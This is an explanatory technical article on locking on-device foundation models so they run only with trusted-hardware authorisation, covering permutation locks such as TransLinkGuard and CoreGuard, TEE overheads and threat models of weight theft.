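# Locking a foundation model so that it runs only with authorisation, and testing the lock against unauthorised use

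## What is a locked model, and what is it meant to prevent?

A locked model is an AI model whose owner has altered its internal numbers so that it works correctly only when the computation includes a secret step, which researchers call authorisation. This can be a key, a trigger hidden in the input, or a small operation inside a protected area of a chip. Someone who copies all the model's files but can't supply the authorisation gets only nonsense from the model. Locks matter because companies now ship valuable models to phones, laptops and other hardware they don't own, and whoever holds a device can usually copy what is on it.

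### Weights, fine-tuning and the transformer layer

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights using a very large set of examples until the outputs are good. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference. A foundation model is a network trained broadly enough to summarise, translate, write code and answer medical questions without separate training for each task.

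Fine-tuning continues a model's training from its existing weights, using a smaller set of examples of one task. It costs far less than the original training because the weights already contain much of what the task needs. Copied weights are therefore useful even to someone whose task the owner never thought of.

Most current language models are transformers, and the locks built for them depend on how a transformer layer does its arithmetic. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, a proposal for locking language models on personal devices, write out a standard layer roughly like this:

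$$
\begin{aligned}
Q &= xW_q,\quad K = xW_k,\quad V = xW_v \\
o &= \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d/h}} + M\right) V W_o \\
y &= \text{norm}(o + x) \\
m &= \text{ReLU}(yW_m + b_m) \\
n &= mW_n + b_n \\
z &= \text{norm}(y + n)
\end{aligned}
$$

The input $x$ is a table with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and $d$ columns. In LLaMA3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, $d$ is 4096. Each $W$ is a matrix of weights and each $b$ is a list of weights. The second line is the attention step, in which softmax turns the comparison scores in $QK^T$ into proportions and information from the other tokens is added to each token in those proportions. $h$ is the number of comparisons that run in parallel, and the mask $M$ blocks information from later tokens. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and "norm" subtracts a row's average, divides by its spread and rescales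 the result with two short lists of weights. The output $z$ becomes the $x$ of the next layer, so the model is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts a language model's operations by whether they use the owner's weights and how much computation they need. Multiplications by weight matrices use the proprietary weights and account for a large share of the arithmetic. The token-to-token products inside attention use no weights, but the computation they need grows with the square of the text's length. Normalisation and similar operations need little computation. The operations most worth hiding are therefore among those that need the most computation, which is a problem because hidden computation is slow. Permutation locks make use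 of the fact that a matrix product is correct only if each column of the input is multiplied by its matching row of weights.

### Models on other people's devices

People usually reach the leading proprietary models through an API (application programming interface), which sends their prompt to the owner's server and returns an answer. This is called black-box access because users see only the inputs and outputs. Users who run the model on their own machine have white-box access, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a view of the code, the weights, the memory and the intermediate results that pass between layers.

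An unprotected model can be easy to steal. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI in mobile apps, describes researchers who looked for models by unpacking apps and searching for the file extensions that common AI frameworks use. A thief can do this on his own phone without time pressure, and the survey rates such attacks as more practical than ones that must interfere with somebody else's phone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, points out that nobody can recall weights after their release. The same is true of stolen weights.

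Owners still put models on devices because a local model keeps the user's data on the device, answers without waiting on the network, saves bandwidth and works offline. Some customers have little choice, because regulation in fields such as healthcare and finance typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). The practice is well established. Apple's third generation of foundation models, for example, includes two that run on devices, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active for any given request.

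*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier lock from much the same group as CoreGuard, set the standard for success that most later work has kept. A thief with white-box access to the device should end up no better off than one with black-box access to a server. This standard is modest in one respect, since black-box access can itself be abused, but it gives locks a definite goal.

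### What the trusted hardware has to do

Many locks, including both of these, keep their secret in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine cannot read its code or data. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are common examples. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment that gives a level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use inside it, or change its code.

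The unauthorised parties that a trusted execution environment (TEE) guards against can include the operating system, the system's administrators and anyone with physical access to the hardware, including its owner. Ordinarily, a computer's owner can read everything on it. A lock that relies on a TEE works only if the TEE prevents this, because the device's owner is the suspected thief.

In this kind of lock, the TEE holds the secret and carries out the authorising step. The graphics processor (GPU) does most of the model's arithmetic outside the TEE, where it can be observed. TEEs are too slow to run the whole model, so the authorising step has to be small.

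The Consortium grants that absolute security does not exist. Its goal for a TEE is that breaking in should not be an "economically or logically viable attack". Its threat model covers software attacks and some basic physical ones, such as monitoring the connections between chips. It excludes long and invasive attacks on the hardware, such as those using electron microscope probes.

It also assumes that the TEE has no exploitable side channels. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as the power it draws or the time it takes. The Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that performs an extra addition for every 1 in a secret number. Someone who measures the power closely enough can read off the number digit by digit. Researchers have demonstrated side-channel attacks on certain TEEs. A person who owns the device is well placed to try one, so this is a real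 concern for on-device locks, although most of the work on them leaves it out.

### Stealing an ability instead of a product

The older view of model theft is close to ordinary piracy. In TransLinkGuard, the owner ships a model customised for one task, and the thief wants an independent copy that does the task about as well. The thief has less than 1% of the labelled training data (examples with the right answers attached). Theft is worthwhile because the stolen weights make up for the scarcity of data for the task.

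Someone who steals a general-purpose model can adapt its broad abilities to new tasks, which CoreGuard, by Li and colleagues, calls foundational capability stealing. The thief chooses the task and will naturally pick one for which he already has plenty of data, so CoreGuard assumes he has the entire training set for it. The owner also finds it harder to decide what to protect, because a defence that hides only the parts of the model specific to one task leaves exposed the general ability the thief wants.

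In one of CoreGuard's experiments, an attacker with plenty of training data gained little from it without the model's weights. The test was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, on which LLaMA3-8B scored 33% without further training. An attacker who fine-tuned the unprotected weights on the full training set reached 53%. An attacker who had the same training set and knew the model's architecture, but had none of its weights, reached 4%.

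LLaMA3-8B is openly available, though, so nobody needs to steal it. Li and colleagues accept that the threat is most practical for specialised models trained on private data, and they give BloombergGPT in finance and Med-PaLM 2 in healthcare as examples, where there are few comparable open models. Where a good open model exists, a thief can start from that instead. The case for a lock therefore depends on how much better the owner's model is than the best free substitute, which varies a great deal from field to field.

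### Proving theft and preventing use

An owner can respond to theft in two broad ways. One, passive protection, leaves the stolen copy working but helps the owner prove where it came from. The usual method is a watermark, a deliberate change to the model that makes it react in a recognisable way to certain inputs. The owner can later test a suspect model with those inputs. Huang and colleagues report that a watermarking tool called THEMIS marked the models in 327 of 403 apps from the Google Play store. They also warn that a thief may spoil the evidence by converting the model to another format, or by adding software that changes how the answers look before users see them.

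Both lock papers raise a more basic objection to relying on watermarks for models on private devices, which is that nobody monitors how those models are used. A watermark helps only if the owner finds the stolen copy and can query it. If a company runs the copy only on its internal systems, the owner may never get that chance.

A locked model is a form of active protection, which aims to make an unauthorised copy useless in the first place. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, make a similar distinction for image and video models, between restricting access to a model's value and establishing ownership after the model is out. They find a shortage of proactive defences for these models. For models on devices, Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defence papers dealt with intellectual property, compared with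 about a quarter of the attack papers. These shares are a crude measure, but they suggest that researchers have been more willing to propose protections than to try to break them.

Active protections differ in how often they require the secret. Under model-level authorisation, one key unlocks the model permanently. MMGuard, a system that Huang and colleagues discuss, comes close to this. It ties a model to a particular Android app and uses the app's own key to recover the packed weights, so a stolen model is useless without the key. But the software that generates the key and unpacks the weights runs on the user's phone, where a determined user can reverse-engineer it. In TransLinkGuard, Li and colleagues describe a more general weakness, which is that anyone can copy the model and the key together once the owner has handed out the key.

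Request-level authorisation requires the secret step for every query. The step stays inside the TEE, and the unlocked model never exists as a file that someone could pass on. TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard both work this way.

The name can mislead, since no one reviews the requests. The TEE in the device authorises whatever the device's user asks, without having to notify the model's owner. This kind of lock ties the model to specific hardware but doesn't restrict who uses that hardware or for what purpose.

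### CoreGuard's threat model

Any claim that a lock is secure depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what he can see and do, and which attacks are left out. CoreGuard's threat model is a useful reference because it is explicit and, in some respects, assumes a strong attacker.

The defender owns the model and may alter it freely before shipping. The defender wants the model to work normally on the device, with authorisation from the device's trusted execution environment (TEE), and to fail everywhere else. The attacker wants to use the model off the device for their own task, and can attempt this in two ways.

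- He can try to use the locked model directly. If he runs it as it stands, he finds out whether the lock has really disabled it. To get good answers he must work out the authorisation step and reproduce it without the TEE.
- He can leave the secret alone and fine-tune the locked model. He copies the exposed weights into a model of the same architecture and trains it on his own data, in the hope that training will repair or bypass whatever the lock has disturbed.

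Li and colleagues consider fine-tuning the more practical route. The attacker only needs a model that performs well on his task, so he does not have to recover the owner's model.

The attacker can see everything outside the TEE, including the locked model's architecture and all its weights on the GPU and the ordinary processor. In CoreGuard's tests, he can also use the TEE's inputs and outputs. The inside of the TEE is assumed to be secure.

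The more recent threat model of Zhou and colleagues gives the attacker only a little labelled data, typically under 1% of the original training set, but adds two advantages that CoreGuard's description of its attacker does not mention. He knows which public checkpoint, or openly released model, the owner fine-tuned into the private one. And where the TEE changes its secret from time to time, he can record the disguised weights after each change and compare them. Both advantages give him something to compare the locked weights with, so a lock that does well against an attacker with unlimited data can still be weak against him. Both are realistic, especially the first, because a company that builds on an open model has private weights similar to ones that are publicly available.

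CoreGuard also leaves some attacks out of scope. Li and colleagues acknowledge that side channels could undermine the TEE, but they leave that problem to existing defences, which they expect can be combined with CoreGuard. They exclude distillation too, in which an authorised user puts many questions to the working model and trains another model on the answers. Distillation requires neither the weights nor the secret, and a lock that allows legitimate queries cannot stop it.

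## Why not encrypt the model or run it all in trusted hardware?

The most obvious way to protect a model is to encrypt its file, so that nobody can read the weights without a key. This works while the file is in storage, but ordinary software can't compute with encrypted weights. An app has to decrypt them into memory, where they stay readable while the model runs, and anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ASGARD*, a proposal for protecting models on phones, point out that many of the apps that do protect their models are open to this attack. A significant share of on-device models have no protection at all.

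Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, and it would solve the problem if it weren't so slow. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) reported that a protocol of this kind had at most a thousandth of the throughput of a neural network running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Most later work therefore encrypts the stored file conventionally, gives the key only to a TEE, and tries to keep the decrypted weights inside it.

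### Running the whole model inside the TEE

If the entire model runs inside the TEE, the device's owner never sees usable weights, and a thief has nothing to fine-tune. The usual objection is that this is slow. *CoreGuard* puts the slowdown at about 50 times, and *LoRO*, a rival method that disguises the weights, puts it at 112 times.

These figures measure different things. The 50, which Li and colleagues cite, apparently comes from a 2018 test in Slalom, where a GPU ran image classifiers, not language models, at least 50 times faster than an Intel SGX enclave did. The 112 is an average delay for language models, from work that tested both Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone. Xiong and colleagues attribute much of that delay to memory. They give 128 MB as the typical limit on a TEE's secure memory on such devices, whereas an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 8 GB even at 8 bits per weight,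 so the TEE has to repeatedly load the model in pieces.

The other large drawback is losing the GPU. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) timed a cut-down LLaMA-2 model at 57 milliseconds per token on a GPU, 448 on an ordinary processor and 554 in a TEE. Moving from the GPU to the ordinary processor made the model almost eight times slower, while the TEE added only about a quarter to the processor's time. The general pattern is plausible, but the experiment deserves some caution because the model had only four layers and the paper lists a desktop processor from a line that doesn't normally include SGX.

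On phones, the TEE usually lacks the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. TrustZone divides a phone into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, which serves as the TEE. Phone makers leave the NPU in the normal world. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B with a 128-token prompt. The computation needed before the first word of the answer took 30.06 seconds on the processor in the secure world, compared with 1.94 seconds with the NPU in the normal world.

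That is a factor of 15, but it applies only to reading the prompt. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together, which suits an NPU, but writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of the NPU idle. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that an NPU made Llama-3-8B 12.5 times faster at reading a prompt but only 1.3 times faster at writing. The overhead of running a model in a TEE therefore depends on the chip, the secure memory, the model and the length of the prompt, and a figure such as 50 or 112 is a poor guide to a device where these differ.

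Protecting the model's memory can also slow the phone's other apps. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory, and a block of several gigabytes is hard to assemble once other apps are running. When Wu and colleagues permanently reserved 8 GB on a 16 GB machine, a database running beside the model slowed from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. When they instead released the memory after each answer, the first token of the next answer took about two and a half times as long to appear.

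### Hiding only some of the weights

Slalom's own remedy was to split the work. The TEE hands every matrix multiplication to the GPU and does the rest itself. To hide the user's data $x$, it first adds random noise $r$, which it uses only once. The GPU computes

$$
(x + r)W = xW + rW
$$

and the TEE subtracts $rW$, which it has worked out in advance. Throughput rose by 4 to 11 times compared with running everything in the TEE. However, the GPU needs the true weights $W$ to do its part. Slalom hides the user's data from the machine, and does nothing to hide the model from the machine's owner.

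Other researchers kept some of the weights inside the TEE and left the rest on the GPU in readable form. Li and colleagues set up four such schemes for language models:

- DarkneTZ puts the last transformer layer in the TEE.
- Serdab puts the first transformer layer there.
- SOTER picks a fifth of the layers at random.
- NPLO, as Li and colleagues call it, protects only the task adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one job and attaches to a general model, whose own weights don't change.

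The first three schemes slow the model down considerably if they hide much of it, because the TEE is slow. For LLaMA3-8B, Li and colleagues calculate that DarkneTZ and Serdab each place about 3% of the model's arithmetic in the TEE, and SOTER 20%. If a TEE is 50 times slower than the GPU, 3% makes the whole model about 2.4 times slower, and 20% makes it nearly 11 times slower. A designer who wants a responsive product will therefore hide very little.

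Protecting only a small part of a general-purpose model is not enough. LLaMA3-8B has 32 transformer layers, and its abilities are spread across them. A thief who faces DarkneTZ can copy 31 layers exactly, fill the missing one with random numbers, and fine-tune the result on his own task. The 31 copied layers still hold most of what the model learned in its original training, so the new layer only has to learn to work with them. SOTER leaves bigger gaps, but each gap sits between layers that still work. CoreGuard assumes the thief has the full training set, which makes the repair easier. In Li and colleagues' tests, all of these schemes left the attacker much closer to having the unprotected model than to having no weights at all.

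DarkneTZ hides the last layers of a network, which makes more sense given that it was designed to protect the people in the training data. Moon and colleagues explain that these layers are the most vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in that data. Hiding them is a reasonable defence against this attack, but it was never likely to keep a language model's general abilities from a thief.

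The value of adapter shielding also depends on what the owner is trying to protect. If the underlying general model is free, the adapter may be the only part worth stealing, and the scheme hides it. But if the general model is proprietary, the scheme leaves it exposed. Shielding also slows the model down, because the computation has to enter the TEE wherever an adapter is attached. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting communication delay as excessive.

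### Disguising every layer

*ShadowNet* (2020) takes a different approach and leaves no linear layer, meaning no multiplication by a weight matrix, in its original form. It was built for image-recognition networks. Before shipping the model, the owner shuffles the weights of each linear layer, and the TEE keeps the secret of the shuffle. When the model runs, each linear layer goes through the same steps:

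1. The GPU sends the layer's input to the TEE.
2. The TEE rearranges the input to match the shuffled weights and sends it back.
3. The GPU multiplies the rearranged input by the shuffled weights.

Simpler operations between the linear layers run inside the TEE. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic and never holds a layer's true weights, so ShadowNet protects far more of the model than DarkneTZ does. The trouble is the traffic. Li and colleagues estimate it for LLaMA3-8B, which has 224 linear layers, with an input of 128 tokens:

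$$
\begin{aligned}
224 \text{ layers} \times 2 &= 448 \text{ transfers} \\
448 \times 3\text{ MB} &\approx 1.3\text{ GB} \\
1.3\text{ GB} \div 1\text{ GB/s} &\approx 1.3\text{ seconds}
\end{aligned}
$$

The 3 MB is an average. A table of 128 rows and 4,096 columns, at four bytes per number, takes up about 2 MB, while some tables inside a layer have 14,336 columns and take up about 7 MB. The 1 GB per second is the rate Li and colleagues give for TrustZone on mainstream mobile hardware.

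They treat the 1.3 seconds as the transfer time for every token, and conclude that transfers alone would take several hundred seconds for a 100-token answer, though their own figures give about 130. The estimate also assumes that the model processes all 128 rows again for each new token. Language-model software normally avoids this by storing its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Each later token then needs only one row, which cuts the traffic to about 10 MB and the transfer time to roughly a hundredth of a second. The 448 crossings remain, and each adds a fixed delay that the estimate leaves out. The 1.3 seconds is therefore a fair figure for the delay before an answer begins, but much too high for each later token.

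Moon and colleagues provide a measurement to compare with the estimate, although it is for a small image classifier, MobileNetV1. Their simulated version of ShadowNet took more than four times as long as unprotected inference. When they kept the crossings but removed the disguise, it took around one and a half times as long. In that test, at least, most of the added time came from applying and undoing the disguise, and less from the crossings that Li and colleagues emphasise.

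### Bringing the NPU into the TEE

Much of the slowdown from protecting a whole model comes from losing the use of the fast chip, so several groups have tried to give the TEE safe access to it. TZ-LLM runs language models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters entirely inside TrustZone, on a small computer with 16 GB of memory and an NPU. The stored model file stays encrypted, and only the TEE can obtain the key.

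A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so the system built by Wang, Shi and colleagues can prepare the next layers while the chip works on the current one. It allocates memory for those layers, loads their weights and decrypts them. They also split the NPU's driver, the software that controls the chip. The full driver has around 60,000 lines of code, which is a lot to trust, so they move only about 1,000 lines into the TEE. Those lines start each protected job and block the normal world from accessing the chip until the job ends. Scheduling and power management stay outside the TEE.

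Compared with an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage for each request, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. That comparison suits a phone that can't keep 8 GB of memory occupied all day, but it favours TZ-LLM. Against a system with its weights already in memory, TZ-LLM's first token was 2.5 to 3.7 times slower in short chats. With longer prompts the gap was only 8% to 21%, because the weights could load while the longer computation ran. A faster NPU would shorten that computation and leave less time for loading, so the overhead could be worse on an expensive phone.

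FlexServe, from the same institute in Shanghai, uses the processor's support for virtual machines to close off memory in small scattered pieces, so it doesn't have to search for unbroken blocks. This cut the time to set aside 8 GB from 6.4 seconds to under 0.6 seconds. Wu and colleagues found that FlexServe generated answers 3% more slowly on average than an unprotected system.

ASGARD puts the model in a virtual machine instead of TrustZone's secure world. A small trusted program called a hypervisor keeps the phone's operating system out of the virtual machine and gives the virtual machine direct control of the NPU, so the manufacturer's NPU software works without changes. The overhead was 2% for MobileNetV1. Across six models, inference ranged from 6% slower to slightly faster than without protection, and the speedup came from rearranging the work to reduce interruptions. None of the six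 was a large language model, and the virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory, so the result doesn't show that ASGARD could handle one.

These numbers are impressive for a method that others had dismissed as 50 times too slow. But they come from prototypes that all ran on one family of chips, Rockchip's RK3588, and physical attacks were out of scope for all of them.

Future phone hardware may make this easier. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, an extension to its processors, creates protected virtual machines without TrustZone's tight limits on memory. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) found an overhead of at most 22%, and slides from Samsung Research (2026) report about 10% for on-device models in a confidential virtual machine. But Moon and colleagues noted in early 2025 that no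 real hardware with Arm's extension was available, and Wang and colleagues wrote in the TZ-LLM paper (2026) that phones still lacked hardware for confidential virtual machines.

### Confidential GPUs in data centres

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already join a trusted execution environment (TEE). In confidential mode, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and the hardware encrypts the data that passes between them. This lets a model's owner run it on someone else's server without the operator being able to read the weights.

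Published overheads vary widely. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found an overhead of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that throughput on one H100, also a Hopper GPU, fell by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100 and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off.

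Most of the spread depends on where the slowdown arises. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 and found that arithmetic inside the GPU ran at almost full speed. The delays came from communication, because each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that sent 181 instructions for each step of the computation, confidential mode made a step 2.4 times slower. When they bundled the instructions, the slowdown fell to 4%. A setup that constantly loads new models slows down considerably, because it has to encrypt all those weights on the way in.

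Asad and Grunseid conclude that running a language model in confidential mode reduces its inference throughput by only 1% to 3% on a well-configured system, and by 30% to 40% on standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they compared runs on the same machine and changed little except the confidential mode. Unlike a laptop, their machine had eight B200s and a server processor with Intel's TDX, the feature that creates the protected virtual machine.

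### Where a lock is still useful

A company that rents servers with confidential GPUs has little use for a lock. It can run the whole model in protected hardware with modest overhead, without exposing even disguised weights. A phone maker may soon be in a similar position, since it controls the secure world, the hypervisor and the NPU driver, and could build something like TZ-LLM into its products. For these companies, the 50-fold slowdown no longer justifies a lock. Protecting the whole model is also safer as long as the TEE is not breached, because a thief gets no weights to copy, study or fine-tune.

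Most companies that want to ship a model don't have this control. An app developer can't install a new hypervisor on customers' phones or rewrite the NPU driver, and the device maker must sign FlexServe's protected program before it will run. Many personal computers pair an ordinary processor with a consumer GPU that no TEE covers. Li and colleagues consider GPU TEEs impractical for such devices at present, and the newer measurements don't contradict this.

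A lock also needs a TEE, so it still depends partly on the device maker. But its small authorising step needs neither gigabytes of secure memory nor access to the NPU. The owner does have to accept that others can read the locked weights.

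## How does a secret permutation make a model depend on authorisation?

A permutation is a reordering, and TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard both lock a model by putting its weights in a secret order. A tiny example shows why this breaks the model. Suppose a layer receives the input (2, 5, 1) and has the weights (1, 0, 3). It multiplies each input number by the weight in the same position and adds the results:

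$$
2 \times 1 + 5 \times 0 + 1 \times 3 = 5
$$

Now the owner moves the last weight to the front, which gives (3, 1, 0). The same input produces a wrong answer:

$$
2 \times 3 + 5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 11
$$

To get the right answer back, someone has to move the last input number to the front as well. The input becomes (1, 2, 5), and every number meets its own weight again:

$$
1 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 + 5 \times 0 = 5
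$$

Reordering the weights locks the model, and supplying the input in the matching order serves as authorisation. The owner hasn't deleted or encrypted anything, so a thief can read all three weights, but he doesn't know which input number each one belongs to.

With three numbers, a thief could try all six orders. But LLaMA3-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, and the number of possible orders, 4,096 factorial, has about 13,000 digits. In the TransLinkGuard paper, Li and colleagues conclude from odds like these that a thief can't recover the order, and they repeat the argument for CoreGuard. These odds rule out blind guessing, but they don't apply to a thief who has something to compare the weights with.

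### Writing the lock as a matrix

A permutation matrix is a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying by it changes the order of a list. The matrix for the example is

$$
\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (2, 5, 1)\,\pi = (1, 2, 5)
$$

Swapping the rows and columns of $\pi$ gives its transpose, $\pi^T$, which undoes the reordering. In symbols, $\pi\pi^T = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it was. Instead of the true weight matrix $W$, the owner ships $\pi^T W$, which is $W$ with its rows in the secret order. An input in the same order then gives the true result:

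$$
x\pi \cdot \pi^T W = x(\pi\pi^T)W = xW
$$

A real weight matrix has thousands of columns, and each works like the list (1, 0, 3). The owner moves whole rows, so all the columns change order in the same way, and a single reordering of the input corrects every output.

Authorisation can take very little computation because it only requires reordering numbers. Multiplying by a matrix with 4,096 columns uses each input number 4,096 times, whereas reordering only moves it to a new position. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well such disguises protect weights, compared nine schemes and classed TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard among those that a TEE can undo with little computation.

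The secret permutation $\pi$ is also small. Each of its 4,096 positions takes 12 bits to store, so it needs only about 6 KB of secure memory.

### Carrying the order through a transformer layer

A transformer layer is harder to lock than a single multiplication because it twice adds a block's input to its output, in the sums $o + x$ and $y + n$ of the standard equations. Addition pairs numbers by position, so if $x$ is in the secret order, $o$ must be in the same order or the sum is meaningless.

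The owner arranges this by reordering the columns of a weight matrix, which set the order of its outputs. If a matrix would normally output (4, 7, 9), moving its last column to the front makes it output (9, 4, 7). Adding this to the reordered input from the example, (1, 2, 5), gives (10, 6, 12). The layer's result is therefore the true sum, (2, 5, 1) + (4, 7, 9) = (6, 12, 10), in the secret order.

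The owner therefore reorders the rows of any matrix that reads a block's input and the columns of any matrix that writes its output:

| Part of the layer | What the owner ships | Order of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | $\pi^T W_q$, $\pi^T W_k$, $\pi^T W_v$ (rows reordered) | Normal |
| Attention output matrix | $W_o\pi$ (columns reordered) | Secret |
| First normalisation | $\gamma_1\pi$, $\beta_1\pi$ | Secret |
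| Feed-forward input matrix | $\pi^T W_m$ (rows reordered) | Normal |
| Feed-forward output matrix and its added weights | $W_n\pi$, $b_n\pi$ (columns reordered) | Secret |
| Second normalisation | $\gamma_2\pi$, $\beta_2\pi$ | Secret |

The feed-forward block is the part of the layer after attention, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the two short lists of weights that rescale a row during normalisation. With an authorised input $x\pi$, the layer computes:

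$$
\begin{aligned}
Q' &= x\pi\,\pi^T W_q = Q \quad \text{(and likewise } K' = K,\; V' = V\text{)} \\
o' &= \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d/h}} + M\right) V W_o\pi = o\pi \\
y' &= \text{norm}(o\pi + x\pi) = y\pi \\
m' &= \text{ReLU}(y\pi\,\pi^T W_m + b_m) = m \\
n' &= mW_n\pi + b_n\pi = n\pi \\
z' &= \text{norm}(y\pi + n\pi) = z\pi
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, $\pi$ and $\pi^T$ cancel, so the attention step receives the same numbers as in the original model. The permutation moves only columns, and each token has its own row, so the tokens stay in sequence. Normalisation works in the third line because reordering the numbers in a row doesn't change their average or spread. Then $\pi$ and $\pi^T$ cancel again before ReLU, and the last matrix restores the secret order.

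Unlike this textbook layer, LLaMA3-8B normalises the input of each block instead of the output, doesn't subtract the average, and uses a different function in place of ReLU. The lock still works because the typical size of the numbers in a row doesn't depend on their order either, and the replacement function also acts on numbers in their normal order.

A thief who copies the files cannot produce $x\pi$. If he feeds the layer $x$ instead, the query, key and value matrices multiply almost every number by the wrong weights. The attention scores are therefore wrong from the start, and the errors carry through to every later layer.

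### A new order for every layer: TransLinkGuard

In TransLinkGuard, Li and colleagues give each transformer layer its own random permutation. Layer 5 might use $\pi_5$ and layer 6 $\pi_6$, so the features that leave layer 5 are in the wrong order for layer 6. The TEE has to reorder them, which it does in the feed-forward block at the end of layer 5.

There are two sets of numbers to convert. The block's new result, $n$, reaches the TEE in normal order, and the TEE puts it into the order $\pi_6$. The TEE also has to convert $y$, which it is about to add to $n$ and which is still in the order $\pi_5$. It does this in a single move:

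$$
y\pi_5 \cdot \pi_5^T\pi_6 = y\pi_6
$$

The first and last permutations in the chain are the identity matrix, so the model can accept ordinary input and give ordinary output. This also leaves the first layer's attention weights and the matrix that follows them in their normal order on the device, so the lock begins at the end of that layer.

With separate permutations, a thief who works out one doesn't automatically get the others, but the computation is interrupted many times. LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers have 31 joins between them, and at each one the GPU has to send data to the TEE and wait for the result.

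### One authorisation for the whole pass: CoreGuard

Using the same permutation in consecutive layers could prevent nearly all of these interruptions. By the equations for the locked layer, an input of $x\pi$ gives an output of $z\pi$, which is already in the secret order. The next layer can then take that output as it is, without the TEE.

CoreGuard uses one permutation for all the locked layers. The TEE puts the features into the secret order once, and the reordered columns then keep them in that order. Li and colleagues call the reordering of rows the protection protocol because it disables the layer. They call the reordering of columns the propagation protocol because it passes the authorisation on to later layers. ShadowNet has no equivalent of the propagation protocol, so it needs the TEE at every linear layer.

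Li and colleagues place the single authorisation in the middle of the network, a position they chose after testing how well thieves did when it was placed elsewhere. In LLaMA3-8B, the first 16 layers run normally with readable weights, the TEE acts at the end of layer 16, and the last 16 layers are locked. The final matrix, which turns features into a score for each possible next word, can have its rows reordered like any other input matrix, so the scores come out in the normal order without using the TEE again.

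CoreGuard relies on a single secret permutation, $\pi$. The first half of the model works correctly, and so does the locked half when features arrive in the right order, so the thief lacks only the connection between them. If he learned $\pi$, he could restore every locked layer at once, whereas with TransLinkGuard he would have to learn a different permutation for each join. CoreGuard's security therefore depends heavily on how well the TEE hides the one step that reorders the features.

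The TEE has to authorise the model once per pass, which is one run through all the layers. A language model makes a pass for every token it writes, so a 100-token answer needs about 100 authorisations.

### Inside the authorisation step

The TEE has to reorder the features without letting an observer match the numbers that enter with those that leave. The simplest authorisation, in which the TEE takes in the features, reorders them and sends them back, would reveal the permutation to anyone watching. If (2, 5, 1) went in and (1, 2, 5) came out, the observer could see that the last number had moved to the front.

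CoreGuard hides the change behind a matrix multiplication and a one-time pad, the same kind of single-use noise that Slalom adds to the user's data. The multiplication is the last one in the layer before the locked half, by the matrix $W_n$. In this layer only, the owner reorders the rows of $W_n$ and leaves its columns alone. The step then runs as follows:

1. The GPU computes $m$, the middle result of the feed-forward block, and passes it to the TEE.
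2. The TEE adds a random pad $p$ to $m$, reorders the sum, and sends it back.
3. The GPU multiplies this by the reordered $W_n$ and returns the product to the TEE.
4. The TEE subtracts the pad's effect, $pW_n$, which leaves the true result, $n$.
5. The TEE adds $y$ to $n$ and normalises the sum, which gives $z$.
6. The TEE puts $z$ into the secret order and sends $z\pi$ to the GPU, which runs the locked layers.

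In symbols, with $\sigma$ for the permutation that the TEE applies to $m$, the middle of the process is

$$
\begin{aligned}
(m + p)\sigma \cdot \sigma^T W_n + b_n &= mW_n + b_n + pW_n = n + pW_n \\
(n + pW_n) - pW_n &= n
\end{aligned}
$$

Li and colleagues use the symbol $\pi$ for both permutations, which works if $m$ and $z$ have the same width. In LLaMA3-8B, $m$ has 14,336 columns and $z$ has 4,096, so a working lock needs a separate permutation for each.

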